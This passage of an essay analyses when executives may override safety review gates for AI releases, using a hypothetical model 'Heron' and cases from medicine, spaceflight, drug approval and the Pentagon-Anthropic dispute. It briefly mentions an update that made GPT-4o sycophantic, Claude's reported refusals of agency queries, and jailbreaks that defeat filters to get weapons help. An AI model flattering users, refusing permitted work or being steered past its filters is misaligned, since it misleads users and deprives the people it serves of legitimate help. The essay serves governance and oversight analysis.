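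Drug alerts have the same weakness. In the intensive care study, prescribers most often justified overrides with "Will monitor," but fewer than half of the orders placed despite a dose alert included an instruction to withhold the drug under a condition such as a fall in blood pressure. An executive who launched Heron with a promise to monitor it closely would likewise have given no one a specific task.

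### Which override rates signal a bad gate

| Setting | How often people overrode | How the overrides turned out |
|---|---|---|
| Drug alerts, outpatients | 53% of alerts | Reviewers judged 53% appropriate |
| Drug alerts, inpatients | 73% of three common types | Reviewers judged about 60% of all overrides appropriate |
| Drug alerts, intensive care | 88.5% of alerts | Reviewers judged 82% of a sample appropriate |
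| Hiring test | 22% of possible exceptions | Managers who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner |
| Bail | 18% of recommendations | 90% of judges did worse than the software and 10% did better |
| Emergency access to records | Too often to count as exceptions | The log was too uninformative to tell |

Overrides worked best when the person knew a specific fact that the rule did not account for, such as a patient's earlier safe use of a drug or a defendant's mental illness, and worst when the person relied on a general impression or a recent shock. Heron's chief executive might know, for instance, that only 20 vetted hospitals will receive the model. That is a good reason to reconsider the finding, but the reviewers could do so themselves if someone told them. Asking for the fact before allowing an override would make some overrides unnecessary and show that others rest only on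 impressions.

No particular override rate proves that a gate is bad. Outpatient prescribers overrode 78 percent of kidney alerts, and Nanji's team judged only 12 percent of those overrides appropriate, so prescribers should have paid more attention to most of the alerts. At Brigham and Women's in 2017 and 2018, prescribers overrode all 37,100 alerts that proposed a different dose because of the patient's kidney function. EHRIntelligence reports that researchers judged 90.5 percent of those overrides appropriate. The outpatient clinics needed to change how prescribers responded to alerts, while Brigham and Women's needed to change the alerts themselves.

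A better measure is the share of all alerts or blocks that people overrode for good reason. It was about 9 percent for the outpatient kidney alerts (0.78 × 0.12) and 90.5 percent for the Boston ones. The developer should repair a gate if most of its blocks deserve an override, and restrict the power to override if most overrides are wrong. A high override rate is therefore a reason to review a sample of the overrides before deciding which to do.

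An override rate near zero does not prove quality either. Reviewers may object so rarely that nobody needs to override them, or they may soften their findings before the decision, as the accountants and auditors did under pressure.

### Why nobody can yet do this for AI releases

The bail researchers had about 600 cases per judge and still considered most of the estimates for individual judges too imprecise to rely on. An AI developer might make only 20 important gate decisions in a year. If Heron's developer overrode its reviewers in four of them, and each override carried a 0.5 percent chance of severe harm, such harm would occur about once in 50 years. A clean record would prove little, because even at a risk of 2 percent per override, four times the break-even figure in the earlier calculation, the developer would have a 45 percent chance of making 40 overrides over ten years without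 severe harm.

Harm may occur long after a release, and investigators may not be able to trace it to a particular model. When a stop override blocks a release, nobody sees what the model would have done, just as nobody sees what a detained defendant would have done if released. Researchers also cannot use the solution from the bail studies, because developers do not assign models at random to strict and lenient executives, and usually one person decides every case.

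No developer is known to publish a log of its gate decisions. The records that the EU's Code of Practice requires could supply much of the information for such a log, but separate memos are hard to count or compare, just as the hospital's access log was hard to audit.

### What a usable log would record

Besides covering every gate decision, the log would need enough detail to show whether overrides turned out better or worse than ordinary releases.

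| What the log records | Example for Heron | What it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| The requirement and its version | Filters must block 95% of attacks, rule of March 3 | Detecting a rule change made to let a model pass |
| The reviewers' first finding, dated, and every later version | June 2: filters blocked 81%, do not release | Detecting pressure to soften a finding |
| The decision, who made it and its type | June 9: release override by the chief executive | Counting overrides, waivers and stops separately |
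| The fact that the reviewers lacked | Only 20 vetted hospitals will have access | Separating information from impressions |
| Each side's forecast | Chance that outsiders defeat the filters within 60 days: reviewers 70%, chief executive 20% | Scoring judgment without waiting for a disaster |
| Promised safeguards, with a name and a date | Head of security to retest the filters by June 30 | Checking that someone carried out the promise |
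| Outcomes at fixed dates | Results after 60 days, six months and two years | Comparing overrides with other releases |

Severe harm is rare, but outsiders defeat filters far more often, so the developer can check forecasts about filters within months. A simple way to score a forecast is to square the difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If outsiders defeated Heron's filters within the forecast period, the reviewers would score 0.09 (0.3²) and the chief executive 0.64 (0.8²). One result could be luck, but several dozen forecasts would give the developer some evidence of who judged these risks better. The developer would still have to assume that people who predict small failures well also predict large ones well.

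Like the reviewers who looked for harm in intensive care, the people who judge the outcomes should not know who made the decision or whether it was an override. Developers could also pool their entries, since seven companies with 20 decisions a year each would together produce 140. They would first have to agree on what counts as a release and what counts as an override. Otherwise, a company with a narrow definition would look safer than one with a broad one.

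Publishing each log entry immediately might change decisions without improving them. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* that judges up for reelection followed recommendations to detain high-risk defendants much more often just before a competitive election. Their decisions returned to normal shortly afterwards, and the rate of misconduct hardly changed. Executives under similar scrutiny might defer to reviewers whether or not the reviewers were right, and reviewers might hesitate to put a strong objection in writing. A developer could limit both effects by giving the full log to its board and an outside examiner immediately, and publishing yearly counts and outcomes later.

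## Official investigations of overrides in spaceflight and drug approval

Investigators of shuttle accidents and disputed drug approvals have sometimes reconstructed a single decision almost hour by hour. These decisions resemble Heron's release more than accounting fraud does, because qualified people disagreed about the evidence, managers were under pressure to go ahead, and the decision could go wrong without anyone being dishonest.

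### The night before Challenger's launch

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, and all seven people aboard died. Hot gas had leaked through a joint in one of its booster rockets. A presidential commission led by William Rogers, a former secretary of state, questioned the people who had approved the launch, and its *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* quotes their testimony at length.

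Two rubber rings, called O-rings, sealed each joint. At ignition, gas pressure had to push the first ring into place within a fraction of a second. Cold rubber is stiffer and moves more slowly. Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at the booster manufacturer Morton Thiokol, compared sealing a joint with cold rubber to filling a crack with a brick instead of a sponge.

NASA's release gate was the Flight Readiness Review. Contractors certified in writing that their parts were ready, and the certification then went up through project managers and the shuttle program manager to the head of space flight at headquarters. Challenger went through this review on January 15, but officials could still raise new concerns until the launch.

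On the afternoon of January 27, Thiokol's engineers in Utah learned that the temperature at launch would be about 26°F. The coldest O-rings on any earlier flight had been at 53°F, and on that flight soot had blown past the first ring. Thiokol discussed the problem by telephone with managers from NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which was in charge of the boosters. Judson Lovingood, one of the managers, understood that Thiokol wanted a delay and suggested alerting Arnold Aldrich, the program manager. Lovingood's superior, Stanley Reinartz, thought Thiokol was only raising questions that needed study, and decided not to tell Aldrich.

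A longer call began at 8:45 p.m. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president for engineering, recommended not launching until the O-rings were at 53°F or warmer. The evidence was mixed, because soot had also appeared after a launch at 75°F, though in a smaller amount. Boisjoly could not quantify his concern when asked. George Hardy, a senior Marshall engineer, said he was "appalled" by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Lawrence Mulloy, Marshall's booster manager, objected that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a flight, after 24 successful flights under the existing rules. He said the new rule might prevent NASA from launching until April.

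Thiokol's staff asked for five minutes to confer and took about thirty. Jerald Mason, the senior manager present, said they had to make a management decision. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, argued against launching until they realized nobody was listening. Mason then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers, including Lund, decided to recommend launching without polling the engineers. They reasoned that the first O-ring could survive three times the worst erosion seen so far and that the second would seal if the first did not. But NASA had classified the joint since 1982 as a point of failure with no backup.

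Thiokol now recommended launching. Reinartz asked whether anyone on the line disagreed, and nobody spoke.

Lund testified that Thiokol had always had to show Marshall that it was ready to fly, but that evening it had to prove that it was not. He did not notice the change until days later. When evidence is inconclusive, reversing the burden of proof in this way allows a launch that would otherwise be stopped. Heron's chief executive could reverse it just as easily by asking the reviewers to prove that someone will defeat the filters, when the gate requires evidence that the filters will hold.

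Better use of the data might have helped the engineers even with the burden of proof reversed. The Rogers Commission later pointed out that the people on the call had compared only flights with damaged O-rings. When the commission added the undamaged flights, which held most of the information, it found damage on all four flights at 63°F or below but on only three of the 20 flights at 66°F or above. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the seven flights with damage would include the four coldest would have been about 1 in 300. That figure somewhat overstates the evidence, because the commission chose its dividing line after seeing the results.

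The officials with authority over the launch heard little or nothing of the argument.

| Official | Position | What he knew before launch |
|---|---|---|
| Lawrence Mulloy | Booster manager, Marshall | Took part in the call |
| Stanley Reinartz | Shuttle project manager, Marshall | Took part in the call |
| William Lucas | Director of Marshall, outside the chain of launch decisions | Heard at 5 a.m. that Thiokol and Marshall had resolved a concern about the cold |
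| Arnold Aldrich | Shuttle program manager | Spoke to Mulloy late that night about the ships that would recover the boosters, but not about the O-rings |
| Gene Thomas | Launch director | Nothing about Thiokol's objection |
| Jesse Moore | Head of space flight, NASA headquarters | Nothing about Thiokol's objection |

Thiokol withdrew its objection, so strictly speaking nobody at NASA overrode it. Hardy had refused to launch without the contractor's agreement, which in effect made Thiokol's approval a requirement, and Marshall's managers obtained that approval by challenging Thiokol's advice until the company changed it. The commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed themselves at Marshall's urging, against their engineers' views, to accommodate a major customer. Thomas never had the chance to consider the 53°F limit because he did not know about it. He testified that he would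 not have launched if he had known, though he had every reason to say so after the accident.

Boisjoly accepted that managers may hear an engineer's advice and decide against it. But Aldrich and Moore received neither the Thiokol engineers' recommendation nor the managers' reasons for rejecting it. If Thiokol had sent NASA both, they could have judged the disagreement for themselves.

### Whether the managers knowingly broke rules

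Marshall had known about damaged O-rings for years. In July 1985, an inspection showed that a primary O-ring had failed and the secondary one had begun to erode. Marshall then placed a launch constraint on later flights, which barred them from launching unless someone lifted it. Mulloy waived the constraint for six flights in a row before Challenger's last one. Moore, Aldrich and Thomas did not know about the constraint or the waivers. The paperwork certifying Challenger for its last flight was several inches thick but did not mention the O-ring problem.

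The commission criticized Marshall's tendency to contain serious problems instead of reporting them upward. Although the managers' conduct looks like an effort to hide a danger in order to keep flying, the commission did not accuse them of a plot.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan reached a different conclusion in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). She had expected to find misconduct, but years of archival research persuaded her that the managers had mostly followed NASA's rules. Each time the boosters came back with damaged O-rings, engineers and managers analyzed the damage, found a reason to think it was within a safe margin, and recorded it as an acceptable risk. The accepted damage then became the standard for judging the next flight. Vaughan called this "the normalization of deviance." In her account, a waiver was a routine form that recorded a technical judgment.

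Some of the testimony supports Vaughan. Boisjoly himself had a written rationale for continuing to fly in normal temperatures. Mulloy said the O-ring question belonged at his own level because the launch broke no written criterion. The booster project did not classify O-ring erosion as an anomaly, so no anomaly report went to Aldrich. But Aldrich testified that NASA required managers to bring critical problems to him, and Lovingood had suggested doing that. Vaughan's account explains the years of flying with damaged O-rings better than it explains Reinartz's silence on the night before the launch.

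The House Committee on Science and Technology, which reviewed the commission's work, blamed years of poor technical decisions more than bad communication. That is compatible with much of Vaughan's argument, though she was less inclined to treat those decisions as individual failings.

A company can respond with enforcement when managers knowingly break rules, but gradual acceptance of deviations is harder to stop because everyone may be complying. Suppose Heron's developer requires filters that block 95 percent of attacks, then grants a waiver for a model that blocks 93 percent. Nothing bad happens, and the next model is only slightly worse at 91 percent, so the developer grants another waiver. By the fifth such release, the filters block 85 percent of attacks and let through three times as many as the rule allows. A reviewer would notice the drift by comparing each model with the original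 rule instead of the previous model.

### Columbia and control over waivers

On February 1, 2003, the shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth, killing its crew of seven. A piece of foam from the fuel tank had damaged the shuttle's wing during launch. Foam had broken off on many earlier flights, and managers had come to see it as a maintenance problem.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found overconfident NASA managers who relied on layers of regulations instead of basic safety principles, though it had expected to find that the agency had built a vigorous safety organization since Challenger. NASA had also accumulated thousands of waivers for parts whose failure could destroy a shuttle, and had not reviewed many of them in ten years. Even if each waiver was sensible when signed, an old one can rest on tests or flight conditions that no longer apply.

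The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's main remedy was for NASA to create an independent Technical Engineering Authority, responsible for technical requirements and all waivers to them (*CAIB recommendations*, 2003). Board member Stephen Turcotte told Warwick that "the programme should not be deciding its own margins."

Under the proposed duties listed by Spaceflight Now, only the authority could grant waivers. A project manager could therefore no longer lift his own constraint, as Mulloy had. The authority would also decide what counted as an anomaly, which would have prevented the booster project from leaving O-ring erosion out of the anomaly reports. It would independently verify that each shuttle was ready to launch. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. The board wanted NASA to produce a detailed plan for the authority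 before the shuttle flew again, but the authority itself did not have to exist by then.

NASA put the new authority under its chief engineer. According to SpaceRef, the group that assessed NASA's preparations for the next flight decided that this met the intent of the board's recommendation because it took technical requirements out of the shuttle program's direct control. The group was judging the design, before the arrangement had faced much pressure. NASA later gave much of the authority to engineers at its field centers, who knew the hardware better but worked closer to the programs they were supposed to check.

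In June 2006, NASA's chief engineer and head of safety declared the shuttle Discovery not ready to fly because foam could still break off its tank. Michael Griffin, the agency's administrator, decided to launch. He argued that the foam endangered the vehicle more than the crew, who could wait aboard the International Space Station for rescue if Discovery was damaged. The two officials accepted his point about the crew and did not appeal, but they kept their objections on the record. Discovery returned safely in July.

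One safe flight does not prove that Griffin was right, since even a risky launch usually succeeds. But unlike in the Challenger decision, the people with doubts did not have to prove that the shuttle would fail, nobody persuaded them to change their findings, and the person who overruled them knew what they thought.

### Eteplirsen and the FDA's reviewers

Duchenne muscular dystrophy is a genetic disease that affects about one boy in 3,600. These boys' muscles make little or no dystrophin, a protein that protects muscle cells, and most of them die between their teens and their thirties. In 2015 the US drug company Sarepta asked the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve eteplirsen, a drug meant to restore some dystrophin in about 13 percent of patients.

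The FDA can grant accelerated approval to a drug for a serious disease before anyone has shown that patients do better. The drug must improve a laboratory measure that is "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit, and the company must then run further trials to confirm it. The dispute over eteplirsen was about how much dystrophin was enough to meet that standard.

The evidence for Sarepta's drug was thin. The first trial had only 12 patients, and after 24 weeks those on the drug did not walk significantly farther in six minutes than those on a placebo. In a later study, 48 weeks of treatment raised dystrophin by an average of about 0.3 percent of the normal level. Only one of the 12 patients with usable results gained more than 1 percent of normal. The reviewers unanimously opposed approval, according to *Agency Scientific Dispute* (Unger, 2016). Ellis Unger headed the office that would normally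 have made the decision. Pink Sheet's *Exondys Approval* reports that he thought patients would need dystrophin levels of 10 percent or more to see an effect on the disease.

Janet Woodcock, who ran the FDA's drug center, rejected the 10 percent threshold and thought even a small increase might help. She also argued that the FDA worried too much about approving a useless drug and too little about refusing one that worked, a mistake that harmed patients who had little say in the decision. That is a serious argument when patients are dying and have no alternative. Her critics answered that approval could also harm patients, by exposing them to the risks of long-term catheters, giving them false hope and discouraging the development of better drugs. The reviewers wanted Sarepta to test much higher doses because the approved dose might be too low to work.

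In April 2016, an outside advisory committee voted 7 to 6 against accelerated approval. On May 4, Woodcock told the reviewers that she intended to approve the drug, before they had finished even their draft reviews. She completed her decision on July 14, two days before Unger completed his dissent. He appealed on July 18.

The appeal went to a board chaired by Luciana Borio, the agency's acting chief scientist. The board could consider only whether Unger had been able to present his case and whether Woodcock had considered the evidence. According to Borio (2016), in *Scientific Dispute Resolution Appeal regarding Eteplirsen*, it answered yes to both. Unger agreed that he had had enough opportunity to argue. Under another FDA procedure, a panel of experts would have advised on the science, but Woodcock and Unger had agreed to skip it. The panel could have taken 50 working days and would have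 reported to Woodcock, who had already made up her mind.

The board was nevertheless troubled by how early Woodcock had pushed for approval. Most of the reviewers had stopped arguing by the time she circulated her draft. One of them knew the scientific literature behind her new arguments well but did not comment, believing the decision was final. Announcing an override too soon can discourage criticism, and here Woodcock lost comments that might have changed or improved her reasoning. The reviewers did keep their conclusions, unlike the accountants in the obedience experiments, who changed their answers under pressure from a superior.

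Woodcock also told the board that Sarepta "needed to be capitalized," meaning that without approval it might not have the money to continue its research. The legal test concerns the drug's likely effect, not its maker's finances. Continued research might help future patients, but a regulator who accepts this argument gives financially weak companies a better chance of approval than strong ones with the same evidence.

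Borio added that, in her opinion, the data did not support approval, and the board urged Robert Califf, the FDA's commissioner, to review the science or appoint experts to do so. Califf declined and deferred to Woodcock. According to Lincoln Daily News, he wrote that he saw no sign that outside pressure had unduly influenced her, but that the flaws in eteplirsen's development should not set a broad precedent. He later explained that he did not think a political appointee should decide on individual products, according to BioCentury's *Califf gives rationale for deferring Sarepta decision* (2016).

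Califf's restraint is easy to defend, but it left Unger without a ruling on his scientific argument. The board could not rule on the science, Borio could only give an opinion, and Califf, the only person with the power to decide, thought he should not use it. The board observed that Woodcock had in effect heard the scientific objection to her own decision and resolved it in her favor.

The FDA approved eteplirsen on September 19, nine weeks after Unger's appeal, and published the internal dispute, including the data, Woodcock's reasons and her colleagues' objections. In his published decision, Califf called for the retraction of a 2013 study that had raised hopes for the drug, according to Retraction Watch's *Amid controversial Sarepta approval decision, FDA head calls for key study retraction*.

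The trials that were supposed to settle the question came slowly. In 2019 the FDA approved golodirsen, a similar Sarepta drug for patients with different mutations, on the same kind of evidence. Unger objected again, and a senior colleague who granted Sarepta's appeal criticized the company for not running eteplirsen's confirmatory trial on time, according to Pink Sheet's *With Sarepta’s Vyondys, US FDA Staff Saw Opportunity To Right Perceived Wrongs*. In November 2025 Sarepta reported that a trial of golodirsen and a third related drug had missed its main goal. Because the drugs work the same way, that result is some evidence against Woodcock's reasoning, but it does not prove that eteplirsen fails. Her case for tolerating uncertainty relied on later trials to correct any mistake, but patients took the drug for years without that check.

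### A political override of the FDA

In December 2011 the FDA was ready to drop the prescription requirement for girls under 17 buying Plan B One-Step, an emergency contraceptive. Kathleen Sebelius, the secretary of health and human services, ordered the agency to refuse. She argued that the maker had not shown that the youngest girls who could become pregnant would understand how to use the drug. Margaret Hamburg, then the FDA's commissioner, said publicly that she and her scientists considered it safe and effective for those girls.

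This was a stop override. Sebelius had legal authority over the FDA but knew much less about the evidence than its reviewers did, and she made the decision less than a year before a presidential election. Supporters of wider access challenged the age limits in court. In April 2013, federal judge Edward Korman found that the decision was politically motivated and scientifically unjustified, and ordered the FDA to lift the restrictions. The FDA approved Plan B One-Step for sale without age limits that June.

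Woodcock's override is easier to defend than Sebelius's in one respect, because Woodcock had decades of experience evaluating drugs and had studied the data herself. However, Plan B's supporters could ask a court to examine the reasons for Sebelius's decision, while Unger could appeal Woodcock's only inside the agency and only on procedure.

### What the records let outsiders judge

| Decision | Record of the disagreement | Who could challenge it | What outsiders could judge |
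|---|---|---|---|
| Challenger, 1986 | A fax with Thiokol's final advice, which left out the engineers' opposition | Engineers, informally, with the managers who had pressed for launch | Nothing until the investigation after the accident |
| Discovery, 2006 | The objections of the chief engineer and the head of safety | Those two officials, who chose not to appeal | The disagreement and Griffin's reasons, before launch |
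| Plan B, 2011 | Sebelius's order and Hamburg's public statement | Supporters of wider access, in federal court | Both sides' reasons, at once |
| Eteplirsen, 2016 | Memos from both sides, the appeal and two rulings on it | Unger, inside the FDA | Most of the evidence and arguments, on the day of approval |

The eteplirsen record is the fullest, but it left out some contacts that might have influenced Woodcock. A later freedom-of-information request produced emails in which Sarepta's officials complained to her about the reviewers' demands and repeatedly begged her for approval, according to Citeline's *Sarepta Complained To Woodcock About Exondys 51 Review Early And Often*. The emails do not prove that the company changed her mind, since she had favored approval as early as 2014. Nobody can use such a request to obtain a private AI developer's emails. If Heron's product team privately pressed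 the chief executive to launch, outsiders would probably not find out unless the developer's own rules required a record of those contacts.

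## Emergency exceptions and how to tell a legitimate one from an abuse

Griffin and Woodcock had weeks or months to hear objections before they overruled their experts. A pilot or a reactor operator may have only minutes, so the rules for both jobs let them deviate from other rules in an emergency. Similar exceptions exist for medical records and software. A developer could borrow from these exceptions to allow Heron's early release in a real emergency, without giving its chief executive an excuse to skip the gate whenever it was inconvenient.

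### How other fields write the exception

| Field | Trigger | Who may act | Scope | Record and notice | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | The public needs immediate protection, and no adequate step within the license is "immediately apparent" | A licensed senior operator, at minimum, must approve | Reasonable action that departs from the license | Call to the regulator within an hour, written report within 60 days | The regulator |
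| Aviation | An in-flight emergency that requires immediate action | The pilot in command | General flight rules, "to the extent required" | Notice to air traffic control of any departure from a clearance, written report on request | The regulator, if it asks |
| Health records | An emergency, as the organization defines it | Whoever the organization's procedure names | The electronic records needed | Automatic log of activity | The organization, regularly |
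| Software | An outage or security flaw that cannot wait | A small emergency group | The urgent fix | Partly completed afterwards | The company, after the fix |

A nuclear plant's license includes technical specifications, such as limits on temperature and pressure. In July 1982 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) voted 5–0 to propose a rule that would let operators depart from these specifications in an emergency, according to Chilk's *Staff Requirements* (1982). Without such a rule, an operator facing an accident that the license did not provide for might have to choose between breaking the law and letting the accident get worse.

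The resulting exception, 10 CFR 50.54(x), requires that no lawful alternative be immediately apparent, but the operator does not have to prove that none existed. The eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, shows nearly the same wording in a newer set of reactor rules. Paragraph (y) requires approval from a licensed senior operator, and NRC's *When Licensees Depart From a License Condition or Technical Specification* explains that this is the lowest-ranking person who may give it. The operator therefore does not need approval from the company's chief executive. 10 CFR 50.72 and 50.73 set the deadlines for the call and the written report.

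Pilots have more freedom. Under eCFR's *Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command* (14 CFR 91.3), a pilot needs nobody's approval to deviate from the rules in an emergency and has to write a report only if the regulator requests one. According to FAA's *Emergency Procedures* (2015), a pilot who departs from an air traffic control clearance must notify the controllers as soon as possible and obtain an amended clearance, which authorizes the new route. Airport operators have a stricter duty, quoted by the online school Virtual Virginia, to report the nature, extent and duration of any emergency departure from the rules in writing within 14 days.

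The regulator can trust pilots partly because they are aboard the aircraft and gain little by inventing an emergency. An executive who releases Heron early may profit, while other people bear most of the danger. An emergency exception for AI releases should therefore require a report every time it is used.

HIPAA, the US law on the privacy of medical information, leaves most of this to each hospital. Its security regulations require hospitals to have a procedure for reaching electronic records in an emergency, to log activity in their systems and to review the logs regularly. They do not define an emergency or specify who may declare one. Under these rules, emergency access became routine at the hospital described earlier.

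In software companies, the exception often applies to a release freeze. *The Site Reliability Workbook* (2018), by Google engineers, includes a sample policy. A service meant to work 99.9 percent of the time can fail for about 40 minutes in four weeks. Once it exceeds that allowance, the team halts all changes and releases, except fixes for security problems and highest-priority faults, until the service is back on target. A sales deadline isn't on the list of exceptions, so nobody has to argue about its importance.

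An urgent change also needs to be reversible, because even one that looks minor can affect more than expected. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework calls for several people to approve changes to critical infrastructure and for procedures that restore the previous state. In July 2025, the company had to reverse a faulty change to a system that mainly managed low-priority work but also ran some live services, according to OpenAI's *High error rates in gpt-4.1-mini API and ChatGPT Search* (2025). One model's error rate rose for about 20 minutes, and ChatGPT's search had problems for about 35.

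### A test for release overrides

These rules suggest eight conditions for an emergency override of a release gate:

1. Specific people will probably come to harm soon if the developer waits.
2. No step that the rules already allow would protect them adequately.
3. The override gives the model to no more people, and allows it to do no more, than the harm requires.
4. The override expires on a stated date.
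5. A second qualified person approves it first, if there is time.
6. The person who decides writes down the reasons at the time.
7. The board and the reviewers hear of it promptly.
8. Someone who took no part in the decision reviews it soon afterwards.

An override without a written record may have been the right decision, but nobody could later tell it from an abuse, because an executive could pick whichever justification looked best once the outcome was known.

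Because the harm must be specific, a general complaint about delay does not justify an exception, even if Heron might speed up medical research. If the gate causes more deaths than it prevents, the developer should shorten it for every model after an open discussion, instead of letting an executive skip it one launch at a time.

Even a specific harm doesn't justify an override if the release is likely to do more damage. The core comparison is:

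**harm per day of waiting × days saved > added risk of skipping the check**

The harm per day includes only harm the release would prevent. If an attack on hospitals is killing two people a day and Heron would save one in four, the figure is 0.5 deaths a day. The days saved are those until the fastest adequate review could finish, which may be far fewer than an ordinary review would take. The added risk is the probability that the release causes a harm the check would have prevented, multiplied by the size of that harm. Both sides of the comparison have to be in the same unit, such as expected deaths.

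The formula also implies that an override should expire. Suppose an urgent review of Heron would take ten days. After that, the override saves no more time, because the review could have been finished, but the unchecked model still puts people at risk. The override should therefore last ten days at most. If the reviewers finish sooner, their finding should replace it.

These estimates will be imprecise in a crisis, and the person who wants to launch will tend to overestimate the harm of waiting and underestimate the risk of skipping the check. One remedy is to use the reviewers' estimate of the risk, since they have tested the model. Another is to require a margin, for example a benefit at least twice the risk, so that a slightly optimistic guess is not enough to justify an override.

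### A filter fix and a cyberattack

Suppose someone posts a trick online that gets Heron to give detailed help with a biological weapon. The developer has a new filter ready. The usual tests take five days, while an urgent review would take one.

The developer may not need an override. It could switch off Heron's answers on biology for a day, which would not count as a release. It could also have written a short review for filter patches into its rules beforehand. OpenAI lists the time taken to patch a newly discovered jailbreak as one possible measure of how well its safeguards work, so a company that follows OpenAI's framework should expect such patches.

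An override becomes reasonable if switching off the answers would itself hurt people. Suppose poison-control centers depend on them and the developer cannot keep the service running for those centers alone. With the old filter, there is a 1 in 5,000 chance each day that someone uses the trick to get past it and cause severe harm. Skipping the one-day review adds a 1 in 50,000 chance of the same harm, because the new filter might have a flaw that the reviewers would have caught. Since the harm is the same in both cases, waiting is ten times as dangerous as skipping the review. The developer should install the new filter now, keep the old one ready, and still finish the review the next day.

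The answer could change if the fix required retraining Heron itself. Retraining can change a model's behavior in ways unrelated to the fix, as when an OpenAI update made GPT-4o sycophantic. If skipping the review of a retrained model added a 1 in 2,000 chance of severe harm, waiting a day would be safer.

Early access for defenders is a harder case. Suppose criminals are exploiting an unknown flaw in hospital software, and the resulting treatment delays are expected to cause 0.5 deaths a day. Heron could help find the flaw, but its reviewers have ruled against a public release because criminals could defeat its filters. Defenders and criminals would use the same ability. OpenAI, when it announced that Astra had reached its Critical threshold, described a model that could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without step-by-step guidance.

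The developer should first ask the reviewers about a narrower release. OpenAI's framework accepts trusted access as a safeguard, supported by measures such as identity checks and limits on use. A release to 20 vetted security teams might therefore pass the gate without an exception, even though a public release would not.

Suppose reviewing that narrower release would take ten days, and that Heron would prevent 40 percent of the deaths in the meantime. Immediate access would then save two lives (0.5 × 0.4 × 10). If skipping the review added a 1 in 1,000 chance that a criminal obtained access or that Heron itself damaged a network, and either would kill 1,000 people, it would add one expected death, and the override would narrowly pass. If the chance were 1 in 400, it would add 2.5 expected deaths, and the override would fail. A public release might save a few more lives, but if it carried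 a 2 percent chance of the same disaster, it would add 20 expected deaths.

Because the result depends so heavily on a guess, the developer should look for ways to reduce the risk instead of arguing over the estimate. It could let the teams use Heron on copies of the software but not on live hospital networks. A second expert should also check the numbers. The attack will go on for days, so there is time to spend an hour on this.

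### A launch moved up to beat a competitor

Heron's review is due to finish on July 10, and a rival plans to launch on June 20. The chief executive wants to launch first. In the earlier example, a two-month delay cost the developer $1 billion, or about $16 million a day. At that rate, waiting for the review would cost more than $300 million.

The override fails the first condition, because nobody comes to harm if Heron launches on July 10. The cost of delay, which the earlier break-even calculation included, is a reason to design a fast gate, and the developer should weigh it when deciding how long reviews may take. Every launch earns money, so if lost revenue also counted as an emergency, the developer could reopen that decision each time and the exception would cover every model it made.

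A rival's launch is no better as a trigger for an emergency exception. If the rival's model is dangerous, releasing Heron does not make it safer. The rival could also cite Heron's new release date as a reason to skip its own review, and each company would then be using the other's plans to justify an exception.

The strongest reply is that users would be safer with Heron than with the rival's model. The added danger to users during a delay could count as harm if the chief executive could demonstrate it. Suppose the rival's model gives medical advice that kills one person every 20 days, and launching Heron early would draw away enough users to prevent a fifth of those deaths. Launching 20 days early would then save 0.2 lives. If skipping the review was expected to cause one death, as in the hospital case, the launch would still fail the test. The developer could also warn the rival, the regulator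 and the public about the bad advice, which would help people who never switched to Heron.

OpenAI and Anthropic both have separate rules for relaxing safeguards in response to competitors. Those rules are open to dispute, but they at least require the company to examine what the competitor has done, and the decision is rarely too urgent for the company to follow them.

### The Pentagon's demand to Anthropic

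Governments can also ask a developer to lift safeguards and can cite dangers that the company cannot check. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company later sought assurances that the military would not use its technology for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon wanted to use the models for all lawful purposes. On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until the end of the week to relax its policies, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up*.

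Anthropic kept its limits. In March the government declared it a supply chain risk under two laws, which let the Pentagon bar its contractors from using Claude in their work for the department.

The Pentagon was concerned that people could die if a model refused to cooperate during an active operation. According to *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Steptoe, the government pointed to refusals by Claude when researchers at one agency put questions to it, and to Anthropic's claim that its terms of use ruled out a possible operation. There is also a democratic argument for the Pentagon's position, that elected officials and the law should determine what the military may do, not a supplier.

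Anthropic argued that the designation was arbitrary, exceeded the department's authority and violated the Constitution. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), another law firm's account, describes the limits as few and notes that Anthropic had since resolved the refusals. The case for the limits is that a weapon with no human in control could kill the wrong people before anyone could intervene, and that mass surveillance can be lawful mainly because nobody could previously carry it out.

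The courts split over the two designations, and neither had to decide whether Anthropic's limits were wise. In August a federal court in California held that one designation was invalid and that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for speaking publicly. In September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority held that the law behind it did not require hostile intent, while the dissenting judge thought it did. Anthropic has challenged the appeals court's ruling. Steptoe notes that the appeals court asked only whether Hegseth's decision was reasonable and resolved ambiguities in the government's favor because national security was involved.

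The Pentagon's demand fails the test for an emergency override because it covered all lawful purposes instead of a named operation and had no expiry date. Hegseth's deadline made the decision urgent for Anthropic, but setting a deadline does not show that anyone will be hurt when it passes. The Pentagon may have been right to want different terms, but claiming an emergency does not strengthen the case for a permanent change to the rules, which the two sides could negotiate or Congress could settle.

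A narrower request might justify an exception. Suppose 40 soldiers are trapped, and a safeguard stops Claude from analyzing intercepted messages that could help locate them. If waiting a day for Anthropic's review would lead to four expected deaths, and lifting the safeguard for that task for 24 hours would lead to 0.5, Anthropic should lift it, provided that no other model or human analysts could do the work in time. This would not justify lifting a safeguard for autonomous weapons the following week.

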